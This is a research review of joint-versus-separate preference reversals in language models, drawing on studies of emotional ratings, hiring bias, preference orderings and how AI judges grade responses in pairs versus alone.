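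*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found similar disagreements in newer judge models, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama 3. The models' scores conflicted with their pairwise choices in 23% to 37% of cases, again counting cases in which only one method produced a tie. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 28% to 23% when the researchers used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Coarse scales therefore explain some of the conflict, but not all.

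Random variation also explains some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate the same responses repeatedly, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) measured how strongly texts expressed particular values, and found that models' ratings varied much more than their rankings did. A reliable comparison and a noisy rating will often disagree even if the judge values the same things in both modes.

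Side-by-side comparison is not always the better guide either. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, changed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores.

### Why models might not reverse

A model's training data may already contain what a person would learn from seeing the second option. The reversal for CD changers disappeared once students knew the usual range of distortion figures. Thousands of product reviews in the training data might provide that range, so the model would rank the changers consistently even in isolated prompts.

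Whether a model uses that knowledge may depend on how it was trained. A model trained to predict what ordinary shoppers would pay does worse if it corrects for their ignorance. Using the knowledge is more likely to help a model that a developer rewards for good advice. But even that model would have little relevant knowledge about an invented attribute, such as experience with a programming language that doesn't exist.

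Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. A model asked about one candidate who has written 70 programs could first estimate how many most applicants have written. That estimate would then be in its context and could serve as the missing comparison. But the model can also reason from the wrong comparison. If it judges a fraud case by recalling other frauds, it might reach the same high award as people who saw only that case.

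Wang and colleagues' results show that training a model to reason doesn't automatically make its scores and choices more consistent. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its scores and choices conflicted in 59% of cases, compared with 30% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 model of the same size. They suspect that training on math damaged its ability to judge responses. A fairer test would use one model and vary only whether it writes out its reasoning.

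A long context can also put options side by side. A shopping assistant may read dozens of product pages before it recommends a product, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have its previous valuations in context. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that including earlier ratings in the context moved a model's separate ratings part of the way toward its joint ratings.

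Long contexts can also change what a model learns. If a developer trains a model to trade goods and rewards it for its final profit, that one reward depends on all of its purchases and sales. A model that made the trades in the dinnerware cycle would lose money within a single episode, and training would make those trades less likely. The argument's assumption of isolation doesn't hold for such training, but what the model learns about trading might not carry over to rating job candidates.

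### Predictions that could fail

The argument from the loss can explain either result after the fact, since a reversal could come from the data and consistency from shared settings. It is more useful if it rules out some results in advance. Researchers should test these predictions with new options, because a model shown Hsee's dinnerware may reproduce the published explanation from its training data.

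1. In isolated prompts, models will give less weight to attributes that are hard to evaluate than they do in joint evaluation. Frequent disagreement isn't enough, because noisy ratings would produce it too. If the shifts go equally in both directions, the prediction fails.

2. Reversals will be more common for unfamiliar or invented attributes than for attributes whose usual range appears often in the training data. Adding the range to an isolated prompt will shrink them. If models reverse just as often for familiar attributes, and the range makes no difference, they are probably copying human answers rather than having trouble evaluating the attribute.

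3. Reversals will shrink when the context contains the other option, and shrink further when it also contains the model's earlier valuation. An unrelated option of similar length should have little effect. If it has the same effect, the cause is the longer prompt and not the comparison.

4. Written reasoning will reduce reversals mainly when it mentions a relevant range or alternative. If it helps just as much without one, the model isn't using it to supply a missing comparison.

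5. Better prediction of human answers won't remove reversals by itself. Among models trained only to imitate the same data, those with a lower loss should match the human rankings in both modes more closely. If they become more consistent than the people they imitate, shared settings are doing more than the argument allows.

6. A penalty for conflicts between isolated and joint prompts will reduce reversals for options that weren't in the training data. The comparison should be with a model trained on the same prompts without the penalty. If both models improve equally, the additional examples are responsible. If neither improves on new options, the missing term in the loss matters less than the argument claims, or the model has learned only to make particular pairs of answers agree.

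The last prediction tests the argument most directly, because testing it changes only whether training penalizes a conflict between prompts. The first four could also hold for a model that learned to be inconsistent in some other way.

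## Do language models value options differently alone and together?

Language models respond to evaluation mode. The clearest evidence comes from ratings of wins and losses, which depend much more on the size of the sum when a model rates many sums at once. Hiring experiments suggest that comparison can also change how much an applicant's gender or ethnicity matters, but most change the question as well as the mode. None of these experiments shows a clean joint-separate reversal.

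### How it feels to win £10

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg asked ten models to rate, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble with even odds. The researchers treat the ratings as a record of how a model translates money into words about feelings, and don't claim that models feel anything.

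In the first of three conditions, each sum appeared alone in its own prompt. In the second, the sums still came one at a time, but the prompt also contained the model's earlier answers. In the third, a single prompt listed all 20 wins and 20 losses, and the model returned a numbered list of ratings.

Marks and Vollberg summarized the strength of the ratings with a curve, fitted separately to gains and losses:

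strength of rating = β × amount^ρ.

Here β is the strength of the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ describes the shape of the curve. If ρ is 1, winning £10 gets ten times the rating of winning £1. If ρ is 0, every win gets the same rating.

Nine of the ten models had received further training to follow instructions. In isolated prompts, their exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, far below 0.88, a standard estimate for people based on their choices. Two of the nine, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, were also tested in the other two conditions.

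| Model and condition | Exponent for gains | Exponent for losses | Strength for a £1 gain | Strength for a £1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, alone | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18.4 | 15.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier answers in view | 0.56 | 0.53 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, all together | 0.96 | 0.87 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 nano, alone | 0.16 | 0.17 | 26.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5 nano, earlier answers in view | 0.34 | 0.45 | 20.8 | 16.2 |
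| GPT-5 nano, all together | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

On these curves, GPT-5 nano rates a £1 win at about 27 and a £10 win at about 39 when each is presented alone, but at about 1.6 and 15 when they are presented together. Hsee and Zhang found a similar pattern in students' ratings of poem sales.

As in that study, ratings given in one list may show only how the outcomes rank. The middle condition is partial evidence against this, because the model still gave one rating at a time and the exponents rose anyway. But those prompts were longer and also included the model's earlier choices between gambles. Runs in this condition also varied a lot, which the averages don't show. Some produced nearly straight lines and others something close to a step.

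### Gains, losses and stocks

In isolated prompts, eight of the nine models gave stronger ratings to gains than to equal losses. People in a similar experiment rated the two about equally, and people usually give losses more weight when making choices. The gap was largest for Gemini 3 Flash, which rated wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which gave stronger ratings to losses than to equal gains for amounts below about £2, and stronger ratings to gains for larger amounts.

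When the models saw all the sums together, this gap disappeared for GPT-5 nano and slightly reversed for Kimi K2.5, which gave losses the stronger ratings. When the models could see only their earlier answers, the gap was no longer clear for Kimi K2.5 but remained for small sums in GPT-5 nano.

The two models gave more consistent results in a second study, which was about stocks. They read that a stock had risen or fallen by up to 12% and that they were equally likely to own it or not, then rated how they would feel if they learned that they owned it. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 in isolated prompts, 0.52 to 0.68 when earlier ratings were visible, and 0.98 to 0.99 when all the price changes appeared together. For a 1% change, gains outweighed losses by about 7 points in isolated prompts. In the other two conditions, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

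The tenth model, Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model, trained only to predict text. Its exponent in isolated prompts was about 0.07, and its rating for £1 was 36.9 for a gain and 28.3 for a loss. Training models to please users therefore can't be the only cause of the gap. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may pick it up from ordinary language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. This evidence is preliminary, because the base model answered an earlier version of the prompts and its provider withdrew it before the main study. Its prompts also never presented the sums together, so the results don't show whether comparison straightens the curve in a base model.

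### Why a new curve isn't a new ranking

The models' ratings rose with the amount won in every condition, so winning £10 ranked above winning £5 whether the models saw the two together or alone. Seeing the sums together gave size more influence on the ratings, but it could not reverse the ranking, because a reversal requires a trade-off between attributes and these sums differed only in size.

The fitted curves show how a reversal might arise if probability also varied. Suppose GPT-5 nano had to choose between a sure £3 and a 50% chance of £10, and valued the gamble at half its rating for £10. The sure £3 would score higher with the ratings from isolated prompts (31.8 against 19.3), but the gamble would score higher with the ratings from joint evaluation (7.6 against 4.7).

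The models' choices didn't follow their isolated ratings in this way. GPT-5 nano and four other models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure sum, even though they couldn't see any of their other answers. A model's isolated ratings can therefore be a poor guide to what it will pick. We can't tell from these choices how a model would price each gamble alone, because a choice always shows two options side by side.

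Marks and Vollberg claim only that comparison can have this effect, because only two models ran in every condition. Their result is still good evidence for the first half of the argument about isolated prompts, that a model gives less weight to the size of an outcome when it has nothing to compare it with.

### Scoring applicants and choosing between them

Hiring experiments come closer to testing rankings, because researchers have asked models both to score applicants separately and to compare them. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 professions. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again.

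The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favored women. When they scored each résumé alone from 1 to 10, women again scored higher, but only by 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model's gap was statistically significant. Rozado's explanation is that biases can stay hidden when a model evaluates one applicant and appear when it compares two.

The increase may be smaller than it looks. If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.09 standard deviations puts the woman ahead in roughly 53% of pairs, which is not so far from 56.9%. Whole-number scores also produce ties, which the model has to break when it is forced to choose. So a slight preference for women could barely show in the scores but be clear in the choices, even if comparing people didn't change how the model valued them.

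Comparison reduced the influence of gender in Bohnet's hiring experiment with people, but that doesn't necessarily conflict with Rozado's result. Bohnet's employers could see that one candidate had a higher score, while Rozado's résumés were closely matched, so the models had little besides gender to base a choice on. The models also chose the applicant listed first 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than gender had. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) warns that such order effects matter more as developers move from scoring résumés to comparing them.

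A model's bias can also depend on the question, even when the evaluation mode stays the same. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), 20 models chose between two people in every question. They picked the woman 56.4% of the time for a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and 48.7% of the time for a harm, such as a layoff or an eviction. If the models simply valued women more, we would expect them to spare women from harms about as often as they chose women for benefits.

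### Does the direction change?

In Rozado's study of résumés, comparison changed the size of the bias but not its direction. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, report that comparison may have changed the direction of bias. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants with the same qualifications by adding languages, hobbies and activities that suggested a gender and one of four ethnicities. Eighteen models compared each variant with the original and scored every résumé separately from 1 to 100.

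When the models scored résumés separately, they ranked those associated with men above those associated with women in all four ethnic groups. When they compared résumés, men still ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian applicants, but women ranked higher among Indian and Malay applicants. The ethnic groups ranked in broadly the same order in both settings, with Chinese and Caucasian applicants ahead.

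The models compared each variant with the original résumé, which listed no hobbies or languages, and never compared a man's résumé with a woman's, so this isn't a joint-separate reversal between men and women. The two settings also used different measures. For comparisons, Tan and colleagues counted how often a variant beat the original. For scores, they counted how often a group included a résumé that matched the highest score for the job, so losing a single point could change the result.

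They found that models depart further from the ideal when scoring (0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when comparing (0.20). For the same reason, this doesn't show that separate evaluation is more biased. The ideal in a comparison is to win half the time, while the ideal in scoring is for all 41 versions of a résumé to tie for first place, which is much stricter. The gap between the most and least favored groups was about the same in both settings.

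Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) found in *FAIRE* that one of five models, Llama 3.3 70B, reversed its highest- and lowest-rated groups when it compared résumés side by side. When it scored résumés one at a time, those associated with Native Americans had the highest average score of five groups (4.50) and those associated with Asians had the lowest (4.40). When it ranked five résumés together, those associated with Asians had the best average rank (2.6) and those associated with Native Americans had the worst (3.4).

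All five models ranked the Native American résumés last, including GPT-4o-mini, which had given them an average score tied for the highest. The agreement across models makes chance a less likely explanation. But score differences of 0.1 points or less are tiny, and Wen and colleagues changed more than whether the résumés were judged alone or together. For the rankings, they also merged five job descriptions into one and built each group from different original résumés. The Native American résumés could have ranked last because they suited the merged job less well.

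Other experiments show that the answer scale can matter even when models see only one applicant at a time. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score Japanese résumés from 1 to 10. Women's names raised the score by an average of 0.16 points, a statistically significant effect in four of the models. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary. On average, every model gave a higher estimate to the version of each résumé written for a man, by about 1% to 3%.

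These two studies also used different models and languages, and they signaled gender differently. Keita and colleagues added words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which accounted for part of the gap. Still, a researcher who found that models favor women in choices and men in salary estimates could easily mistake an effect of the scale for an effect of joint or separate evaluation.

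The hiring evidence is therefore stronger for a change in the size of a bias than for a change in its direction. Even the change in size is uncertain, because choices and scores aren't on the same scale. Hsee avoided this problem in the original hiring study by asking for a salary in both joint and separate evaluation, but none of these experiments did the same with models.

### Coherent in pairs

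Some researchers argue that models have coherent preferences. In an early study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its decisions were largely consistent with maximizing a single measure of value, more so than human participants' decisions.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used language models' choices between pairs of options. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), it fitted a Thurstonian model to these choices, which assumes that each option has a fixed score. In every comparison, random noise raises or lowers each score, and the language model picks the option with the higher total. If the Thurstonian model fits well, one ranking can explain nearly all the choices,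 and any contradictions are noise.

Even if such a ranking fits well, it can't reveal a joint-separate reversal, because all the data come from joint evaluation. A model could rank options in one order every time it compares them and in the opposite order every time it judges them alone.

For example, the invented employer from earlier values each program at $150 and each grade point at $3,500 in joint evaluation, but he is only a tenth as sensitive to programs in separate evaluation. This example adds a new candidate, M.

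| Candidate | Programs written | Grade average | Value in joint evaluation | Value in separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 70 | 3.0 | $21,000 | $11,550 |
| M | 40 | 4.0 | $20,000 | $14,600 |
| S | 10 | 4.9 | $18,650 | $17,300 |

In pairs, he prefers J to M, M to S and J to S, so his choices contain no cycle. A researcher could work out his joint values from some pairs and use them to predict the rest correctly. But his separate values put the candidates in the opposite order, which the researcher would find out only by asking about each candidate alone.

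Willingness to pay has the same limitation if researchers infer it from choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models would pay for features by having them choose between options with different features and prices, so its dollar amounts describe joint evaluation. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) is closer to separate evaluation, since models accept or reject a single sum of money for putting up with an inconvenience. Translating the prompt from English usually raised the sum models required, in some cases by a factor of up to 100. Giving the same models the same trade-offs in both formats would test whether the mode matters, provided the language and wording stayed the same.

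### More than one ordering

Chawla and colleagues question whether models have a single ranking even when they compare options in pairs. They asked seven models with publicly downloadable weights to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. For each pair, the models judged which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, which joke was funnier, or which person a runaway car should hit.

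Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If each option had a fixed score and the rest was noise, the model should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the researchers held the prompt wording and the order of the options constant. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

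Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it follows the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although none of the three rankings contains a cycle. This is the voting paradox from political theory, in which voters with consistent rankings can produce circular majorities.

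A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking, but the number of rankings varied widely. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car, while its choices about the jokes required the equivalent of about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about the car required nearly five.

This suggests a possible cause of joint-separate reversals that the researchers didn't test. A model might have one ranking of programmers that puts experience first and another that puts grades first. If it used the first ranking more often when comparing programmers and the second more often when rating a single résumé, its average judgment would reverse without either ranking changing. To test this, researchers could estimate the rankings from the model's judgments of pairs, then check whether mixing the same rankings in different proportions explains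 its separate ratings.

### What models say and what they choose

Other research compares models' stated values with their choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions about general principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then asked the models to choose between two actions in specific cases. Between the general question and the specific cases, the share of answers that followed a principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

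This inconsistency is real, but it isn't between joint and separate evaluation, because a principle isn't one of the options in the later choice. Someone can also reasonably make exceptions to a general rule they accept. The study's procedure is more relevant here than its result. Gu and colleagues started a new session for each question because models that see their earlier answers often try to stay consistent with them. This tendency fits the idea that isolated prompts help inconsistencies persist, though they give it as a reason for their design and don't measure it.

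The blog post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports a closer match to the human experiments. It describes 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In its example, a business has one sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job and another with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. A model recommends calling the first lead but prices the second higher in a separate session.

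This resembles the reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets and has the same ambiguity, because the question changed from which lead to call to what price to sell each one for. The pricing question also refers to "each lead," so the model may have seen both leads when it set the prices. In that case, both evaluations would have been joint, and the change of scale would have to explain the result. The second lead is also worth more on average ($280 against $240), so the price may be the more sensible answer here.

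### The missing experiment

A literature search found no experiment that gave a current model a less-is-better problem, or an evaluability problem like the CD changers, in both joint and separate evaluation. Such an experiment would be fairly simple, since it would ask for a price every time and vary only whether the options were presented together or alone.

| What the model sees | What it prices |
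|---|---|
| Product J alone | J |
| Product S alone | S |
| Both products | J in one prompt, S in another |
| J with an unrelated product | J |
| S with an unrelated product | S |

Researchers would ask for one price per prompt, even when the prompt showed two products. This would avoid the problem in the study of wins and losses, where the joint condition also required a list of answers. The unrelated product would control for the longer prompt. Researchers would also need to swap the order of the products.

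The main measure would be J's lead over S when the model sees both options, minus J's lead when it sees each option alone. In Hsee's CD changer study, the difference was $68 when students didn't know the usual range of distortion figures and −$9 when they did. A positive difference would show a shift toward J, but not necessarily a reversal.

Repeating every prompt with the attribute's range included would test the evaluability explanation, as it did for the CD changers. The test should use an invented attribute, such as a rating on a scale that no manufacturer uses, so that a model can't already know the range.

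A less-is-better version would need one plainly worse option. For example, one toolbox might hold 20 working tools, and another the same 20 plus five more working tools and four broken ones. The researchers could also use the original scarf, ice cream and dinnerware, since Vonasch and colleagues have published their materials and data, but those results may already be in the models' training data.

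The experiment should use many different products, because running the same prompt many times may add little. If the model gave the same price for a toolbox a thousand times, we would still know little about how it prices other products. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 studies from *Many Labs 2* with GPT-3.5. They couldn't analyze six of the studies because the model gave almost the same answer on every run.

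Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Marks and Vollberg spent about $70 on access to the models for both of their studies.

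## Do AI judges reverse when they grade responses in pairs?

AI judges, the models that grade other models' answers, sometimes rank two responses one way when they score each alone and the opposite way when they compare them. The best evidence for these reversals comes from older models and from responses that look better than they are. Most disagreements between the two formats are milder than a reversal, because separate scores often tie and a judge comparing two close responses may pick either one.

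Developers use AI judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as giving advice, have no answer a program can check. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* lists several uses for a score on a single response. A developer can have a model write many answers and keep the highest-rated one, send each request to the model that handles it best, or train one model on the best answers of several others. To compare two models, a developer can instead show the judge an answer from each and ask which is better.

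An AI judge evaluates responses separately in pointwise scoring and jointly in pairwise scoring. As with human feedback, the scale usually changes along with the evaluation mode, so a conflict between scores and choices may not come from the mode.

### Rewriting an answer without improving it

Tripathi and colleagues tested how easily an irrelevant feature sways an AI judge when it grades responses in pairs and when it grades them one at a time. They began with 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting rules that a program could check. One prompt asked how to pay taxes and required exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords, and bullet points in one paragraph. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed every rule, then rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering.

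The judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. They were told to consider only whether an answer followed the formatting rules, so an answer and its rewrite deserved the same grade. When the judges compared the two side by side, they still tended to prefer the rewrite, though they could declare a tie.

The flip rates come from a second experiment, which used open-ended questions from the MT-Bench collection. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts, and asked the judge to choose again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

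| Style of the rewritten answer | Flips when scored alone | Flips when compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

All four judges flipped more often when they graded responses in pairs (32% to 38% on average) than when they graded them alone (9% to 10%). Larger models did not consistently flip less. In pairs, the large Llama judge flipped more often than the small one, while the large Qwen judge flipped less often than its smaller version.

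Some of these flips may be reasonable, because politeness or confidence can improve an answer to an open-ended question. That reasoning doesn't apply to the formatting experiment, where tone had nothing to do with the task.

Each flip rate measures how often a judge's verdict changes after a rewrite, within one format. The rates show that pairwise verdicts are easier to change, but they don't measure how often the two formats rank the same answers in opposite orders.

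### Stable or insensitive?

In the formatting experiment, the judges gave an answer and its rewrite identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when grading them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs when comparing them side by side. A tie was the correct result, because both versions followed the rules equally well. But a judge that gave every answer a 6 would also produce a tie every time, and no rewrite could change its ranking. Separate scores may therefore be stable partly because they are insensitive to differences between answers.

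Tripathi and colleagues also tested answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules. Before the researchers changed any answer's style, the two large judges usually ranked the answer that followed the rules first, both in pairs and in separate scoring, especially when the other answer broke several rules. When the researchers made the rule-breaking answers more assertive, accuracy fell sharply in pairs, mainly when the answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed in separate scoring.

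Separate scores therefore did pick up real differences in quality. However, a broken formatting rule is a definite fault that a judge can find by reading one answer. A difference of degree, such as which of two correct explanations is clearer, may be harder to detect when each answer is read alone.

The results in *Reference-Free Rating* suggest that a coarse scale can hide differences that a judge is able to detect. Twelve judges scored 5,000 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had preferred one response to the other. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two in 42.5%, and scored it lower in 7.4%. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to 27.1%, while the preferred response scored higher in 61.2% and lower in 11.7%. Most of the ties that disappeared became rankings that matched GPT-4's preference.

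When this judge scored responses separately, it tied them more often than it put them in the wrong order. The weakest judge on the five-point scale, InternLM2.5 20B, tied 69.0% of pairs and did little better than chance on the others. Neither result shows a joint-separate reversal, because the preferences came from a different model.

### Judgments that improve with a comparison

More recent research has found that pairwise judgments can be more reliable. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied models that respond to nearly every personal problem with reassurance. People advising on the same problems sometimes offered comfort, sometimes a challenge and sometimes practical help. To train a model to vary its responses in this way, the researchers needed a judge that could tell these approaches apart.

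Two judge models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, assessed six replies to each of 300 situations. In one method, the judges scored each reply alone on how comforting it was and how well it supported the person's own choices and grasp of reality. In the other, they compared each reply on those two qualities with a human reply to the same situation.

The two judges agreed on which of two replies better matched the human one 74.6% of the time when they scored replies separately and 87.7% of the time when they compared them directly. The correlation between their judgments also rose, from 0.36 to 0.71. Kumar and colleagues calculated that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven judgments per reply with separate scoring, but only 1.6 with comparison.

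Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. All four of Tripathi's judges were easier to sway when they graded responses in pairs, and judges that all favor assertive answers would agree more often. Kumar and colleagues therefore also checked the judgments against rankings by people with experience of giving advice. Comparisons matched the majority 73% of the time and separate scores 63% to 69%, a smaller advantage than comparisons had in agreement between judges.

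The judges also compared each candidate with a fixed human reply rather than with a rival candidate. The human reply gave them a shared reference point, much as the range of distortion figures did for Hsee's students. With separate scores, the researchers had to calculate the difference between two ratings, so errors in either rating affected the result.

Comparison helped less when the judges assessed the quality of the advice, including its tone, truthfulness and potential for harm. Separate quality scores were already fairly reliable, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.78 between judges. The researchers also trained one model on replies chosen by comparing their quality and another on replies chosen by scoring each separately. Truthfulness ratings rose above the original model's by 0.24 to 0.31 points on a seven-point scale with comparisons and by 0.26 to 0.32 with separate scores. The model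 trained with comparisons matched the appropriate approach slightly more often (28% against 26%), but each result comes from a single training run.

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judge models predicted British participants' ratings of how news posts made them feel. For each case, the models received a participant's profile and a screenshot of a post. They either predicted the rating from 1 to 7 or compared two cases and predicted which had the higher rating. The table shows how often each method ordered two cases the same way as the participants' ratings, counting ties as half.

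| Judge and feeling | Scored alone | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, calm or activated | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.4, in control or not | 70.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, negative or positive | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, calm or activated | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, in control or not | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, negative or positive | 76.5% | 76.5% |

Comparison was better in five of the six rows and made no difference in the last. But it also used far more judgments. Shi and colleagues used the Elo chess rating system to combine about 60 comparisons per case into a ranking. Each separate score came from a single judgment. Averaging many separate scores might have produced some of the same improvement.

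### What judges hear in pairs

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, studied judges that listen to speech and rate its quality. They changed one feature of a clip at a time, then had the judges score clips alone or compare the changed clip with the original. They presented the pairs in both orders, which mattered because one judge chose the second clip in 91.6% of its decisive comparisons in one test.

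Three examples show how different the formats can be. The last column counts a tie as half a win.

| Change to the clip | Judge | Separate scores | Preference for the changed clip in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 decibels | SQ-LLM | No difference | 59% |
| One second of silence at each end | UniSRM | Identical in 86% of cases | 7% |
| Richer wording with the same meaning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Leaned toward the concise version | 66% |

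All five judges that compared clips chose the louder one more often, by an average of 58% to 42%. Human listeners chose it 61% of the time. But turning up the volume doesn't improve the underlying speech, and developers who trained a speech model with these judges might just make it louder.

The preference for richer wording is harder to classify. In one pair, the concise sentence said that "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide," and the richer version said much the same thing at greater length. On average, the judges preferred the richer versions 71% of the time. Listeners preferred them 55% of the time, which could be due to chance. Adding silence to the concise clip or repeating its sentence didn't make the judges choose it more often, so they weren't just favoring longer clips. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence its choice barely reduced its preference for the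 richer versions, from 70.1% to 69.5%.

Some differences that the judges detected also mattered to listeners. Most judges preferred neutral speech to sad speech in pairs, and listeners preferred it even more strongly. Several judges also gave sad speech lower scores when they graded it alone, so their preference didn't depend on comparison.

### Easier to notice, but not more relevant

The evaluability hypothesis fits the speech results well. A judge given one clip has little basis for deciding whether it is loud or richly worded, but a second clip gives it something to compare the first with. Comparison can therefore give a feature more weight even when the feature is unimportant, as Sunstein warned. It could help a judge recognize which piece of advice is more challenging, but it could also lead the judge to reward a clip for being louder.

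A simpler explanation, as with Rozado's résumés, is that judges give each quality the same weight in both formats, and a choice reveals a slight preference that scores may hide. This could explain much of the result for matched answers. It doesn't easily explain why assertive answers that broke a rule did better against answers that followed every rule when the two were judged in pairs than when they were scored separately. In those cases, tone had to outweigh a real fault, so comparison probably increased the influence of tone.

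Comparing options side by side sometimes makes people rely less on an irrelevant difference, as Li and Hsee found for a programmer's minority status. Tripathi's judges, however, still used differences in tone when comparison made them obvious, despite instructions to consider only formatting. Confident answers may often be better in the models' training examples, which would make tone a useful clue in general but a misleading one when only formatting should count.

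### Telling a reversal from noise

A judge can also contradict its own verdict simply because two responses are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) analyzes this with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models on pairs. When two responses differ in quality by 0.2 on the model's scale, the better one wins 55% of the time, so two independent verdicts conflict in about half of cases. When they differ by 3, the better one wins 95% of the time, and verdicts conflict in only 9% of cases.

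Six AI judges compared 200 school texts for how easy they were to understand, seeing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most widely separated quarter. The smallest Gemma model gave the same verdict only 22% of the time overall, but its final ranking matched the teachers' ranking about as well as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent 78% of the time. Frequent contradictions therefore don't necessarily make a judge's overall ranking wrong.

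Most of the speech results aren't joint-separate reversals either, because one format shows a preference and the other shows a tie or a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest to a reversal. It showed a clear preference for richer speech in pairs, but Huo and colleagues report only that its separate scores leaned toward concise speech, so that half of the reversal is uncertain.

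Rankings can also reverse between two joint evaluations. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 judges rank three responses at a time, then replaced one response with another. The judges swapped the order of the two remaining responses in 7% to 17% of cases. Some of these swaps may be noise, but they show that a judge may not have a single joint ranking to compare with its separate scores.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest evidence of a reversal. The study used 319 pairs in which one response followed the instructions and the other didn't but looked impressive. GPT-3.5 ranked the better response first in 52% of pairs when it scored each response alone, but in only 36% when it compared the two. The separate scores were averages weighted by probability, so ties should have been rare. GPT-3.5 must therefore have ranked at least 16% of the pairs,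 or about 52, correctly when it scored the responses separately and incorrectly when it compared them.

Random errors can't explain why GPT-3.5's accuracy fell below 50% in pairs, because they would only pull it toward 50%. Comparing the responses must have made the model favor the deceptive ones. But this isn't a full reversal across the whole set, because the model's 52% accuracy when scoring responses alone is too close to chance to show that it preferred the better ones. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 78% alone to 68% in pairs, which extra noise could explain. GPT-4o's fell only from 88% to 86%.

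Jeong and colleagues tested four models in both formats on ordinary responses from MT-Bench, and all four were more accurate when they compared responses in pairs. GPT-4o matched human preferences 69% of the time in pairs and 52% of the time when it scored each response separately. The separate scores in this test were not weighted averages, so ties may explain part of the gap.

When the judges made mistakes on deceptive responses, they had often noticed what was wrong with the worse response but given it too little weight. The researchers asked the judges to explain their choices and read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the fault.

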